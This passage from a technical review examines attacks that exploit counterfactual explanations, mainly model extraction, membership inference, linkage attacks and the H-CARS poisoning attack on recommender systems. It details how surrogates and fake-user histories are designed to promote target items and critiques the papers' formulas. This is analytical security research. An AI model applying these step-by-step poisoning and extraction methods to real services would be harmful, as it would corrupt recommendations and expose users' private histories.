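Treating explanations as ordinary training examples can also make a surrogate misplace the decision threshold. Suppose a bank approves anyone who earns at least 40,000. It rejects an applicant who earns 20,000 and explains that 40,000 would have been enough. A surrogate trained on "20,000, reject" and "40,000, approve" will tend to put the threshold halfway between, at 30,000. Wang and colleagues call this decision boundary shift. To correct it, they submit the explanation as a new query and ask for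 its explanation, which will be just below 40,000. A surrogate trained on the two explanations puts the threshold close to 40,000.

For a linear classifier, one such pair is provably enough to recover the whole boundary. The two explanations lie at equal distances on either side of the boundary, so their midpoint is on it and the line between them is perpendicular to it, which together determine the boundary. There is no such proof for neural networks. In tests on five datasets, averaged over 100 runs, the method's surrogates matched the original model's predictions more often than its rivals' did when queries were few. The differences shrank as the number of queries grew, because enough predictions will train a good surrogate without explanations.

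The remedy requires a service that explains approvals as well as rejections, and a bank has little reason to tell successful applicants how they could have failed. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, assume that the service explains only rejections. They still train the surrogate on each explanation, but the training loss penalises it only when it places the explanation on the rejected side of its boundary. Training therefore no longer pushes the boundary far from the explanations.

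| Dataset | Predictions only, all available queries (Aïvodji and colleagues) | With explanations, 1,000 queries (Aïvodji and colleagues) | Explanations as ordinary examples, 400 queries (Dissanayake and Dutta) | Explanations with the changed loss, 400 queries (Dissanayake and Dutta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 81% | 94–95% | 91% | 94% |
| COMPAS | 71–85% | 92–94% | 92% | 96% |
| Credit default | 89% | 98–99% | 89% | 99% |
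| Home equity loans | – | – | 91% | 96% |

The table gives fidelity on test data. The two studies trained different networks, so their results are meaningfully comparable only within each study. Dissanayake and Dutta's figures are the more convincing evidence of a leak. They balanced the classes in the income and credit data, and the other two datasets were already nearly balanced, so a surrogate that gave everyone the same answer would have had a fidelity of only about 50 per cent.

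They also analyse how fidelity depends on the number of queries. The line from an input to its closest counterfactual explanation meets the boundary at a right angle, so every explanation gives the attacker a flat surface that touches the boundary at one point. If the approved region is convex, meaning that it has no dents, these surfaces enclose it more tightly as their number n grows. For inputs with d features, the expected share of disagreements shrinks in proportion to

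$$n^{-2/(d-1)}$$

Halving the error takes twice as many queries with three features and about 23 times as many with ten. In the experiments, the error fell faster than this.

The explanations were less useful when they lay further from the boundary. On the home equity data, with 200 queries, the changed loss gave 96 per cent fidelity with the closest possible explanations. Fidelity fell to 82 per cent with explanations from a method that looks for realistic applicants, many of whom the model would approve by a wide margin.

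### Finding out whose data trained the model

Explanations can also help an attacker determine whether the model's training data included a particular person, which is called a membership inference attack. *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attack based on the distance between a person's data and the counterfactual explanation. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the examples it uses, so people in the training data should need larger changes to get a different result. The simplest version of the attack labels someone a member if the distance exceeds a threshold. A more elaborate version first trains other models on similar data to estimate the distances to expect for non-members.

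The evidence of a leak is weak on two of the three real datasets. The attack's score is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that it rates a random member as more likely to be a member than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Every version of the attack scored between 0.50 and 0.51 on the income data and a set of hospital records. The best score on the home equity data was 0.68. When set to wrongly flag only 1 per cent of non-members, the attack identified 5 per cent of members.

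The best score came from explanations produced by a generative model, but to get it they had to reverse their rule and label people as members if the distance was short. They suggest that generative models tend to produce examples close to their training data, and that this outweighed the mechanism they had proposed, the movement of the boundary. The original rule did work on synthetic data with many features, especially with large networks. More recently, *Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks Against Synthetic Data* (Babaei, Wang and Lautraite, 2026) reports successful attacks that used only a set of counterfactual explanations, without access to the model. If this result holds, a collection of explanations remains a risk after the service has stopped answering queries.

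Some methods disclose a record outright. A bank might explain a rejection by showing the applicant the approved customer who resembles her most. If she recognises the customer from his age, job and district, for example, she can also see his income. Goethals, Sörensen and Martens (2023) call this an explanation linkage attack in *The Privacy Issue of Counterfactual Explanations*. Meel, Nomeir and colleagues (2025) describe it in *What If, But Privately* as an attempt to extract private attributes from such an explanation.

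### What carries over to recommenders

The last of these leaks applies most directly here. Each item in an ACCENT explanation is an interaction on which the recommender trained, so nobody has to infer its presence in the training data from distances. Linkage is also possible. Someone who knows that an acquaintance has watched two unusual films could recognise his account from an explanation that names both. Other explanations for that account would then reveal films she did not know he had watched.

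Model extraction transfers less well to recommender systems. A loan applicant's income can change by any amount, but an item is either in a user's history or not, and a counterfactual explanation of a recommendation can only delete items. Deletions have no geometric direction, so they provide no right angles from which to reconstruct a boundary. Wang and colleagues' method of explaining the explanation also fails, because further deletions cannot restore A and B. The nearest equivalent is the smallest-set property, which already gives the attacker two histories that differ by one item but fall on opposite sides of the change in recommendation. Unlike in the classifier studies, however, the output for the shortened history is only ACCENT's estimate.

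A yes-or-no classifier has one boundary, while a recommender has one for every pair of items that could change places in a ranking. The 1,682 films in MovieLens-100K form about 1.4 million pairs, and an ACCENT explanation mainly concerns the pair formed by X and its replacement. Dissanayake and Dutta's formula does not strictly apply to histories made of ones and zeros, but if it were applied with one feature for each film, halving the error would take about 2⁸⁴⁰ times as many queries.

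An attacker can do better than that only because recommenders have a simpler structure than these counts suggest. If every film has an embedding of 32 numbers, about 54,000 numbers describe how all the films relate to one another. An explanation involving one submarine film is then also evidence about other films with similar embeddings. A surrogate that uses embeddings, or one trained on ordinary interaction data, can make use of this. The classifier studies therefore make it plausible that explanations help an attacker copy a recommender, but their fidelity figures can't be used to estimate how much explanations would help.

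Another difference is how the attacker queries the model. In the classifier studies, he can submit any details and get an answer at once. NCF's inputs are ID numbers, so he cannot submit a made-up history. He has to either open an account, build the history and wait for the operator to retrain the model, or use existing users' histories if the service lets him.

### Whose explanations the attacker can obtain

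An attacker with access only to his own accounts learns about the model but not about anyone else's history, since he made up every history that the explanations mention. He can design these histories to be informative, for example by making two of them differ in one item. He can also spread his queries over many accounts so that each looks like a regular user, as Aïvodji and colleagues point out. But the number of accounts is limited, and forty-seven accounts with ten recommendations each yield at most 470 explanations at a time. Their histories may also be unlike those of real people, and the poor results with randomly generated people on the income data suggest that this would be a handicap.

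An attacker gets much more from an interface that explains any user's recommendations. With ten recommendations for each of the 943 users in MovieLens-100K, he could collect up to 9,430 explanations, all based on real histories. He would learn about the users as well as the model.

The length of the explanations limits how much of one person's history an attacker could recover this way. In the tests of ACCENT on NCF, an explanation contained about 4.7 films, and the average user had roughly 135 interactions. Explanations of all ten items on a user's list would therefore name at most 47 of the 135, or about 35 per cent. For RCF, with 2.8 films per explanation, the maximum is 28 films, or 21 per cent. The real figure would probably be lower, because the same influential films are likely to appear in several explanations. The estimate also assumes that explanations for items lower on the list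 are as long as those for the first item, the only one tested. It covers a single list, so an attacker who came back after the recommendations had changed could learn more.

H-CARS assumes the more generous kind of access. In Chen and colleagues' attack model, the attacker can query one interface for a user's top-k list and another for counterfactual explanations for any user and target item, and can also see part of the interaction matrix. Access to part of the matrix is a reasonable assumption for a shop or review site that displays ratings publicly. The explanation interface is harder to justify. Chen and colleagues do not name a service that has one, and a company that offered it would disclose its customers' histories to strangers, a privacy failure even if nobody used the explanations for poisoning.

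A feature meant to explain recommendations to users only needs to show each person the explanations for their own account. A "because you watched" label gives an attacker even less information, because it is not a counterfactual claim and none of the inequalities above follow from it.

Between these extremes, an attacker could persuade real users to share their explanations, perhaps in return for a useful service, or take over existing accounts. Dissanayake and Dutta mention a benign version of such sharing, in which loan applicants use crowdsourced information to judge their chances before applying. An attacker using either method would have real histories to work with, but only for the users he had reached. Chen and colleagues did not test H-CARS with explanations from a limited group of users, or from the attacker's own accounts alone.

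## Training a copy of the recommender from its explanations

H-CARS uses the explanations only to train the attacker's surrogate, so any advantage they give the attacker must come from making the surrogate a better copy of the recommender.

Chen and colleagues published H-CARS as a short paper in July 2023. *Unveiling the Betrayal of Counterfactual Explanations within Recommender Systems*, by Chen, Huang and colleagues, presented the same attack at a workshop on counterfactuals. They aimed to show that explanations meant to make recommenders more transparent could also make them less secure. As the surrogate, they used a recommender that Chen, Shi and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Neural Collaborative Reasoning* (NCR). The H-CARS and NCR papers have different first authors named Chen, but Yongfeng Zhang is an author of both.

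### A recommender made of logical clauses

NCR treats each recommendation as a claim of the form "if this user interacted with these items, she will interact with that one". For the user in the earlier example, who has A, B, C and D in her history, the claim about item X is

$$e_A \wedge e_B \wedge e_C \wedge e_D \;\rightarrow\; e_X$$

Each e stands for the event that she interacts with the item, ∧ means "and", and the arrow means "implies". A statement in which several conditions together imply one conclusion is a Horn clause, which gave H-CARS its name. In logic, "p implies q" is equivalent to "not p, or q", and "not both p and q" is equivalent to "not p, or not q". One can therefore rewrite the clause using only NOT (¬) and OR (∨):

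$$\neg e_A \vee \neg e_B \vee \neg e_C \vee \neg e_D \vee e_X$$

NCR uses this form because it then has to learn only two operations instead of three.

To evaluate the clause, NCR turns it into a calculation with vectors. A small neural network combines the user's embedding u with the embedding of each item i to produce an event vector:

$$e_{u,i} = W_2\,\phi\!\left(W_1 \begin{bmatrix} u \\ i \end{bmatrix} + b_1\right) + b_2$$

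Training sets the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and the function φ replaces negative values with zero. A second network, NOT, turns one vector into another, and a third, OR, merges two vectors into one. For a history of four items, NCR applies NOT four times, then applies OR four times to merge the results and the event vector for X into a clause vector. It shuffles the items during training so that their order makes little difference.

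The score for X is the cosine similarity between the clause vector and a vector T, which stands for "true". Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. NCR sets T at random before training and keeps it fixed, so training adjusts the rest of the model to fit it.

NCR is a reasonably good recommender. Chen, Shi and colleagues tested it on MovieLens-100K by hiding one film from each user's history and ranking it against 100 random films. NCR placed the hidden film in the top ten 69 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for matrix factorisation and 63 per cent for a form of neural collaborative filtering. In a version of NCR that also uses likes and dislikes, reversing the clause so that X implied the history reduced how often the hidden film was in the top five from 55 to 51 per cent.

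H-CARS depends on the logic being only approximate. In strict logic, the clause could not represent a counterfactual explanation. The user interacted with A, B, C and D, so all four negated terms are false, and the clause is true exactly when e_X is true. The same applies if A and B are missing, so removing them could never change the answer. NCR avoids this problem because its event vectors don't have to be either true or false. When Chen, Shi and colleagues pushed the vectors towards true or false, depending on whether the user had liked the item, rankings became much worse. NCR is better understood as a neural network laid out like a logical formula than as a system that carries out deductions.

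Chen and colleagues say they chose NCR to capture the logic of the recommender they were copying. NCR also makes it easier for the attacker to check whether the surrogate agrees with an explanation. It takes the history as an input, so the attacker can leave A and B out of the clause and calculate the score again. With matrix factorisation, the attacker would have to retrain the surrogate without A and B, because the history affects a score only through training.

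### What an explanation adds to the training data

Suppose the attacker can see the histories of many users who watched X. Most of them also watched the films A, B, C and D, and almost everyone has watched C. These histories give little basis for telling which of the four films best predicts that someone will want X, so a surrogate trained only on them might give X a high score mainly because a user watched C.

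The explanation tells him that without A and B the recommender would not have recommended X to this user. H-CARS turns this into a second clause, built from the rest of her history:

$$c^{CF}_{u,X} = \neg e_C \vee \neg e_D \vee e_X$$

The full clause should be true, because the recommender did recommend X to her, while the reduced clause should be false. A surrogate that relies on C gives both clauses a high score, so training has to make the score depend on A and B instead. Chen and colleagues describe this as weakening spurious correlations. For an attacker, a correlation is spurious if the recommender does not use it, even if it reflects something real about people's tastes. A good copy should also learn any coincidence that the recommender has learned.

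There is some evidence that NCR needs this help. In *Counterfactual Collaborative Reasoning*, Ji, Tan and colleagues (2023) measured how often removing one item from a user's history changed a model's top recommendation on MovieLens-100K. The recommendation changed in 17 per cent of cases with NCR and in 22 to 26 per cent with three other models that take histories as input. They picked the item using a score that also rewarded items that could sustain the recommendation alone, so the figures may understate how sensitive all four models are. NCR seems to spread its reliance more evenly over a history than the others do, and counterfactual explanations show the attacker which items the original recommender relies on most.

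Outsiders could not calculate these explanations themselves. Tran and colleagues note that ACCENT needs the recommender's gradients and Hessian, which only the operator has.

H-CARS uses only part of each explanation. Its training objective has no term for the replacement Y or for the fact that X should keep its place if only A or only B is missing.

Treating the reduced clause as false also exaggerates ACCENT's explanation. In the earlier example, Y overtakes X by an estimated 0.03, which leaves X in second place if no other item passes it. The recommender would still rate X above more than a thousand other films. Decision boundary shift in the classifier studies had a similar cause. A more faithful version for recommenders would only require the surrogate to rank Y above X when A and B are missing.

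Another mismatch is that ACCENT estimates the effect of retraining without A and B, whereas the surrogate only drops them from its input. The event vectors for C and D still contain the user's embedding, which training may have fitted to her whole history. The surrogate may then have to ignore some of the embedding's information about her to agree with the explanation.

The length of the history may also matter. Chen, Shi and colleagues gave NCR only the five most recent interactions. The formulas in H-CARS use the whole history, and Chen and colleagues mention no limit. If they kept the limit of five, a typical ACCENT explanation for NCF, which names nearly five films, would either remove the whole history or include films that were not in it.

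### The three parts of the training loss

The surrogate's training loss adds up three terms:

$$L = L_{fa} + \lambda_1 L_{cf} + \lambda_2 L_{reg}$$

The first concerns observed ("factual") interactions, the second counterfactual explanations and the third the laws of logic. Chen and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.76 for MovieLens and 0.68 for Yelp, so explanations had considerable weight. The first two formulas cannot be right as printed, and they appear in the same form in the preprint and Chen and colleagues' published paper.

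The first term should teach the surrogate to rank items that a user has interacted with above items that she hasn't:

$$L_{fa} = -\sum_{u}\sum_{x \in I_u^+}\sum_{z \in I_u^-} \log\left(sim(c^+_{u,x}, T) - sim(c^-_{u,z}, T)\right)$$

Here x is an item from the user's positive set, z is a randomly drawn item that she has not interacted with, and the two clause vectors share the same history but have different conclusions. Chen and colleagues call this the Bayesian Personalized Ranking (BPR) loss, which Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012) introduced in *BPR* to train recommenders directly on the order of items. However, when the surrogate ranks a pair the wrong way round, the difference is negative and its logarithm is undefined. Before training, this would happen for about half of all pairs, and those pairs are the most important ones for training the surrogate.

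The usual BPR loss, as *Debiased Explainable Pairwise Ranking from Implicit Feedback* (2021) gives it, first puts the difference through the sigmoid function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. NCR does the same, after multiplying the difference by 10:

$$-\ln \sigma\!\left(10\left[sim(c^+_{u,x}, T) - sim(c^-_{u,z}, T)\right]\right)$$

If the real item scores 0.7 and the random one 0.4, the loss is about 0.05. If the scores are reversed, the loss is about 3.05, which strongly pushes training to correct the order. Two cosines can differ by at most 2, so without the factor of 10 the loss could never fall below about 0.13, even for a perfectly ranked pair. Chen and colleagues most likely used NCR's loss and left out the sigmoid when they wrote up the formula.

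The error in the counterfactual term is more serious because it reverses the meaning:

$$L_{cf} = -\sum_{u}\sum_{x \in I_u^+} \log\left(sim(c^+_{u,x},\, c^{CF}_{u,x})\right)$$

Chen and colleagues write that the two clause vectors should be "very distinct", but their loss falls as the vectors become more alike, from 1.61 at a similarity of 0.2 to 0.01 at 0.99. Because training minimizes the loss, a surrogate trained on the printed formula would learn that removing A and B makes no difference, which is the opposite of the explanation. The formula is also undefined when the similarity is zero or negative, although one would expect a negative similarity if one clause is true and the other false.

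The intended loss probably falls as the vectors move apart. Deleting the minus sign would do this, but the loss would then have no lower limit as the similarity approached zero, and would still be undefined for negative similarities. Another possibility is −log(1 − sim), which is 4.61 at a similarity of 0.99 and 0.22 at 0.2, and is also defined for negative similarities. Both are guesses, and nothing in the paper indicates which is right. Either version would make the reduced clause false only indirectly, by moving it away from a full clause that the ranking loss is pulling towards T.

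It is also unclear which items the sum covers. As printed, x comes from the user's positive set, which normally contains items she has interacted with. Explanations, however, are for recommended items, which she has not interacted with. Chen and colleagues may have added recommended items to the set or asked for explanations of films already in the data. They write that 60 per cent of interactions generated explanations, which slightly favours the second reading. Adding recommended items would make more sense for an attacker, because interactions mostly show users' behaviour rather than the recommender's.

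The third term keeps NOT and OR close to their logical meanings. For example, applying NOT twice should return the original vector, so the term includes a penalty of

$$1 - sim\left(NOT(NOT(e)),\, e\right)$$

averaged over all event vectors, including those that arise in the middle of a calculation. Similar penalties cover other laws, such as that "x or false" equals x. Chen, Shi and colleagues got the best recommendations when they gave this term a weight of 0.1, although on MovieLens-100K it raised the share of hidden films in the top ten only from 68.9 to 69.4 per cent. More weight is not always better. *Neural Logic Reasoning* (2020), which describes NCR's predecessor, attributes the harm from too much weight to the fact that recommendation involves reasoning about noisy data.

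In H-CARS, λ₂ is only 0.0001 for MovieLens and 0.00001 for Yelp. The NCR paper used the same two values, for MovieLens and Amazon data respectively, to weight a different term, an ordinary penalty on large parameters. The H-CARS paper may therefore have reported the weight of that penalty by mistake. If the values are correct, the logical laws had almost no influence on the H-CARS surrogate. Judging by the laws' small effect in NCR, this would not have reduced the surrogate's accuracy much.

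### The surrogate with and without explanations

Chen and colleagues tested the surrogate separately from the rest of the attack by copying an NCF recommender on MovieLens with three surrogates: NCR with a counterfactual loss that uses the explanations, NCR without that loss, and WRMF, a matrix-factorisation model. They compared the surrogates by precision at 10, the share of a surrogate's ten recommendations that also appear in a reference list. NCR with the counterfactual loss did best, and its lead over NCR without it grew with more training data. They present the results only in a graph.

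The comparison between the two versions of NCR is the most direct evidence that explanations help an attacker, because the versions differ only in the counterfactual loss. When H-CARS does better than another attack, the reason could be its surrogate, its method of designing fake users or the explanations. The comparison with WRMF is less informative, since NCR also beat matrix factorisation in ordinary tests without explanations.

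The significance of the result depends partly on what the reference list contained, which Chen and colleagues do not specify. If it contained the original recommender's recommendations, the test measured how well the surrogate imitates that recommender. The list may instead have contained films that users went on to watch, in which case the test measured how well the surrogate predicts people's tastes. A surrogate could improve at predicting tastes while becoming a worse copy, which would make it less useful to an attacker, who needs a model that shares the original's mistakes.

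The misprinted loss also makes the result harder to interpret. If the code followed the printed formula, the surrogate learned to produce similar outputs with and without the items in the explanation. Training a model to tolerate missing items can make it more accurate because it then relies less on chance patterns in the training data, even if the explanations contain no useful information. Comparing this surrogate with one trained with randomly chosen films deleted, instead of those in the explanations, would have shown whether the explanations helped.

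The growing lead is somewhat surprising, because explanations were introduced to make up for limited interaction data and so might be expected to help most when data are scarce. Chen and colleagues attribute the result to a synergy between explanations and interactions. A simpler possibility is that the number of explanations grew as well. If 60 per cent of interactions always generated explanations, doubling the interactions also doubled the explanations.

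Incomplete histories could have the same effect. An attacker who can see only A, B and C in the user's history would build the reduced clause from C alone, while the recommender still has D. He would teach the surrogate that X should not follow from C, which may be true, but would miss that X should not follow from C and D together. With more data, the reduced clauses come closer to the histories that ACCENT considered.

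Chen and colleagues did not report the hit ratio of H-CARS with the counterfactual loss switched off, so it is unknown how much the improvement in the surrogate strengthens the final attack. A small gain in precision might not change which films the fake users should watch.

### Training on false explanations

More than four in ten of ACCENT's explanations for NCF were wrong. Even if removing A and B would have left X in first place, the counterfactual loss pushes the reduced clause towards false. The surrogate then overestimates how much X depends on A and B, and underestimates how much it depends on C and D.

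This may not harm the attack much, because A and B still have the most estimated influence and so remain sensible items to put in a fake user's history. The attack suffers more when ACCENT chooses the wrong films, particularly if it repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake. The evidence that ACCENT favours best-sellers is mixed, but if it does, the surrogate will overestimate how strongly best-sellers lead to other recommendations. The attacker would then fill the fake users' histories with popular films, making the attack resemble the much simpler bandwagon attack.

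Ji and colleagues offer some evidence of how false counterfactuals affect NCR. They changed some of the likes in a user's history to dislikes, or the reverse, until NCR predicted a different next item, then added the altered history and the new item to the training data. On MovieLens-100K, this raised the share of held-out films that NCR ranked in the top ten from 68.0 to 70.5 per cent. But the method worked best when they discarded examples in which NCR gave the new item a score below about 0.7. When they repeated the process with the improved model, its accuracy fell with each round, which they attribute to accumulated errors in the generated examples.

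An H-CARS attacker has less protection against such errors. Without the recommender's scores, he cannot tell whether ACCENT predicted a wide or a tiny margin between Y and X. He could train the surrogate on interactions first and then ignore explanations that conflict strongly with its predictions, but this would also remove the explanations it could learn most from. Chen and colleagues do not mention any filter.

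Chen and colleagues tested the surrogates only on NCF, using explanations from ACCENT, so their results already include the effect of false explanations. If the test did measure imitation, and the code did push the clauses apart, the correct explanations helped the surrogate more than the false ones harmed it. A similar test on RCF, for which about four in five of ACCENT's explanations were correct, would have shown how much the errors hindered the attacker.

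## Designing the fake users

Once the surrogate is trained, the attacker no longer needs the explanations. He can use the surrogate to solve the two-level problem of choosing the fake users. Solving it directly takes a lot of computation, so H-CARS uses a shortcut from an earlier attack.

### The cost of solving the problem directly

The direct method changes the fake histories slightly, retrains the surrogate, and uses the result to choose the next change. A fake interaction can affect all of the many small updates that make up training, so its exact effect on the finished model depends on every update.

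Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, point out that the memory needed to trace the fake users' effect back through training grows with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training steps. A service with ten million users and items combined and embeddings of 64 numbers has 640 million parameters, and storing them for 200 steps would take about 500 gigabytes. Tang and colleagues therefore use approximations, such as tracing the effect back through only the last few steps.

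Keeping the surrogate's parameters fixed while changing the fake data takes less computation, but it leaves out the retraining through which poisoning works. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (2024) describes the two-level methods as a response to this simplification. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) still uses a two-level method, with a surrogate trained on public interactions.

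### Working backwards from the desired result

*Data Poisoning Attack against Recommender System Using Incomplete and Perturbed Data* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2021) introduced the shortcut in an attack called RAPU-R. The attack first determines where the target item's embedding should be, then searches for a fake user who would make training move the embedding there. Its surrogate is a matrix-factorisation model, so two-dimensional embeddings are enough to show how the attack works.

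Let p be a user's embedding and q an item's. A real user u gives the target t a predicted score of p_u · q_t. The attacker cannot change her history, so he looks for the shift ε in the target's embedding that would raise her score most:

$$\epsilon^* = \arg\max_{\epsilon} \; p_u \cdot (q_t + \epsilon)$$

The score has no maximum, because a longer shift in the right direction always raises it. For a shift of fixed length, the best direction is that of p_u, and Zhang and colleagues set ε* = p_u. In the first section's example, the real user was at (0.9, 0.1) and the target film at (0.1, 0.9). The shift would move the film to (1.0, 1.0) and raise her predicted score for it from 0.18 to 1.

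The next step takes this new position and produces an embedding for a fake user m. Because m will have watched the target, training tries to bring m's predicted score for it close to 1. RAPU-R looks for the embedding with the smallest loss if the film were already in its new position:

$$p_m^* = \arg\min_{p_m} \; w\left(1 - p_m \cdot (q_t + \epsilon^*)\right)^2$$

Here w is the weight of the interaction. In the example, the loss is zero for any embedding whose two numbers add up to 1, including the real user's, (0.9, 0.1). A fake user with that embedding gives the film a score of only 0.18 when the film is in its old position, so training can reduce the loss by moving the film. With w equal to 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, one training step on this loss moves the film to about (0.25, 0.92) and raises the real user's score for it to 0.31.

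The attacker can give the service a fake user's interaction history but not an embedding. The last step therefore turns the embedding into filler items, which are the items the fake user interacts with besides the target. RAPU-R looks for items whose predicted score for m is close to 1. In the example, a film at (1.0, 0.2) scores 0.92, so it would be a good choice. The search covers only the most popular tenth of items, because an attacker with incomplete data can estimate their embeddings more accurately than those of less popular items.

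RAPU-R then starts on the next fake user without retraining the surrogate. Zhang and colleagues justify this by assuming that a small amount of fake data hardly changes most embeddings other than the target's. RAPU-R was more than ten times faster than Tang and colleagues' attack.

### The same steps in H-CARS

H-CARS replaces the inner product with a clause in its surrogate, NCR. For a real user with items 1 to j in her history, the first step takes the surrogate, the history and the target's embedding, and produces the shift that brings the clause closest to the vector T for "true":

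$$\epsilon^* = \arg\max_{\epsilon} \; sim\left(\neg e_{u,1} \vee \dots \vee \neg e_{u,j} \vee e_{u,t+\epsilon},\; T\right)$$

The last event vector uses the shifted embedding t + ε. Because the clause passes through several neural networks, the best shift has no closed-form solution like ε* = p_u, and the attacker has to search for it numerically.

Chen and colleagues then require the part of the training loss that involves the target to be no higher after the shift:

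$$-\sum_{u \in U \cup U'} sim(c^+_{u,t+\epsilon}, T) \;\le\; -\sum_{u \in U \cup U'} sim(c^+_{u,t}, T)$$

U is the set of real users and U′ the set of fake ones. As printed, the condition can hold without any fake users. If the attacker chose the shift to raise the total similarity for the real users, their terms in the sum already satisfy it. The formula treats every real user as having interacted with the target, but most have not, and real training pushes the target's score down for those users. RAPU-R's version of the condition includes each user's recorded 0 or 1, although Zhang and colleagues then drop the real users' terms because the attacker cannot control them.

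The third step takes the shifted embedding and produces a fake user m and its history I_m:

$$m^*, I_{m^*} = \arg\max_{m,\, I_m} \; sim(c^+_{m,t+\epsilon},\, T)$$

H-CARS adds this user to the training data and repeats the process, choosing each shift based on all the target items. The experiments used five targets and limited each fake user to 100 films on MovieLens or 15 businesses on Yelp.

Chen and colleagues do not describe how they search for the history. They cannot try every possible history, because there are about 10¹⁶³ ways to choose 100 of MovieLens-100K's 1,682 films. They call the algorithm greedy, which may mean that it adds the most useful item at each step. They also do not say what changes between rounds. If the surrogate and the targeted real users stayed the same, each round would produce the same fake user.

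A more basic problem is that the formula measures only how true the clause is after the shift. A fake user pulls the target only if the shift makes the clause truer than it was before. RAPU-R has the same weakness. In the example, a fake user at (−0.125, 1.125) has zero loss with the film in both its old and new positions, so training on that user does not move the film.

With clauses, this can also happen because an implication with a false premise is true whatever its conclusion. If the surrogate finds it implausible that the fake user would interact with some of the items in its history, the clause may count as true wherever the target is. NCR follows logic only loosely, so it is unclear how often this would happen. Maximising the increase in similarity would avoid both problems:

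$$sim(c^+_{m,t+\epsilon}, T) - sim(c^+_{m,t}, T)$$

### DL-Attack

Huang and colleagues' attack on neural recommenders, which Chen and colleagues call DL-Attack, also starts from the desired result, but it trains a whole model to represent it. For each fake user v, it first trains the surrogate normally, with only the target in v's history. It then continues training with an extra term in the loss:

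$$l = L + \lambda\left(\|\hat{y}_v\|_2^2 + \eta \sum_{u} l_u\right), \qquad l_u = \max\left\{\min_{i \in L_u} \log \hat{y}_{u,i} - \log \hat{y}_{u,t},\; -\kappa\right\}$$

L is the ordinary training loss, ŷ_v contains v's predicted scores, and L_u is the top-k list of real user u. The sum covers real users who have not rated the target. The term l_u is positive while the target scores below the last item on the user's list, and stops falling once the target's score exceeds that item's score by a margin set by κ. Training therefore concentrates on users who do not yet have the target on their lists. The squared term keeps the fake user's scores small, and λ and η set the weights of the extra terms.

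The result is a model that still predicts real users' behaviour but already tends to recommend the target. Huang and colleagues choose the items with the highest predicted scores for v as its filler items. They reason that training gives high scores to items in a user's history, so filling v's history with high-scoring items should help produce such a model. This rule of thumb is plausible, but they do not prove it.

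DL-Attack also varies the filler items. Each time it chooses an item, it multiplies that item's chance of being chosen for later fake users by a constant. On MovieLens-100K, a constant of about 0.9 worked best and gave a higher hit ratio than no reduction. H-CARS has no comparable rule, so it may keep choosing the same few films.

This method trains the surrogate once for each fake user, far less often than a direct solution would. This was still slow, so on MovieLens-1M Huang and colleagues created five fake users at a time.

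Another of their tests shows that the attacks depend heavily on fake users interacting with the target. With 5 per cent fake users on MovieLens-100K, DL-Attack's HR@10 for random targets fell from 0.0151 to 0.0064 when they stopped adding the target to every fake history. The simpler attacks fell to about 0.0025, the same as with no attack.

### Estimating the effect of each fake rating

By default, Fang and colleagues design the fake ratings to promote the target item to the 400 real users who most affect its predicted scores, as estimated with influence functions. On Amazon music ratings, with fake users equal to 0.5 per cent of real ones, this gave an HR@10 of 0.152, compared with 0.136 for targeting all users and 0.094 for targeting 400 random users. On Yelp, targeting all users did slightly better than targeting the influential ones, with 0.230 against 0.226.

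They then estimate how a small change in the rating w that fake user v gives item i would move the item's embedding:

$$\frac{\partial q_i}{\partial w_{v,i}} = \left(\lambda I + \sum_{u \in \Omega_i} p_u p_u^\top + p_v p_v^\top\right)^{-1} p_v$$

Ω_i is the set of real users who have rated the item, I is the identity matrix and λ is the weight of a penalty on large embeddings. As in Li and colleagues' earlier attack, the estimate comes from a condition that any fully trained model meets, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for every change in the rating. If every embedding is the number 1 and λ is negligible, the embedding of an item with four real ratings moves by a fifth of the change in the fake rating. With 99 real ratings, it moves by a hundredth.

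The formula treats the fake user's embedding as fixed, so it leaves out how a filler item can affect the target by changing that embedding. RAPU-R and H-CARS depend on this effect. The formula also applies only to matrix factorisation. Huang and colleagues did not compare their attack with this one because that would have required deriving the influence function for NCF. ACCENT now estimates influence for NCF, so an attacker with a neural surrogate could try a similar calculation.

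| Attack | Surrogate | Retraining during the design | Data assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAPU-R | Matrix factorisation | None | Part of the interaction data, possibly with errors |
| H-CARS | NCR | Not specified | Part of the interaction data, top-k lists, and counterfactual explanations for any user |
| DL-Attack | Neural recommender similar to the real one | Once per fake user | All interactions, though 30 per cent of ratings worked almost as well |
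| Influence functions | Matrix factorisation | None to estimate a rating's effect | All ratings, or a subset close to the target item |

*Spattack* (2025) argues that an attacker often cannot obtain all, or even much, of the interaction data. H-CARS needs only part of the data, but it depends on the generous access to explanations described earlier.

### Where the method can fail

The surrogate's embeddings have no fixed relation to those of the real model. Rotating every embedding in a matrix-factorisation model by the same angle leaves all its predictions unchanged, so a shift from (0.1, 0.9) to (1.0, 1.0) in the surrogate can't be carried over to another model. The attacker therefore transfers only the fake histories, which work if the films that pull the target towards real users in the surrogate also do so in the real recommender.

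Zhang and colleagues found evidence that fake users designed against one recommender often work against others. They used their attack, RAPU-R, to design fake users on a matrix-factorisation surrogate, then tested them on three recommenders, counting a hit when any of five target items reached a user's top 50. On MovieLens-100K, with 5 per cent fake users, the hit ratio rose from 0.054 to 0.096 on matrix factorisation and from 0.081 to 0.195 on neural collaborative filtering (NCF). But fake users who watched the targets and random other films raised it to 0.139 on NCF, so about half of the gain there didn't depend on how RAPU-R chose the other films.

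Choosing fake users one at a time can also produce a poor set. The first may be the best single choice, but the next ten may largely duplicate its effect. Zhang and colleagues compared RAPU-R with Tang and colleagues' attack in 24 tests. RAPU-R did better in nine of the twelve tests with 0.5 or 1 per cent fake users, but in only two of the twelve with 3 or 5 per cent. On Amazon video data with matrix factorisation, RAPU-R's hit ratio fell from 0.121 to 0.107 as the number of fake users rose from about 240 to 400, while the other attack's rose from 0.130 to 0.149.

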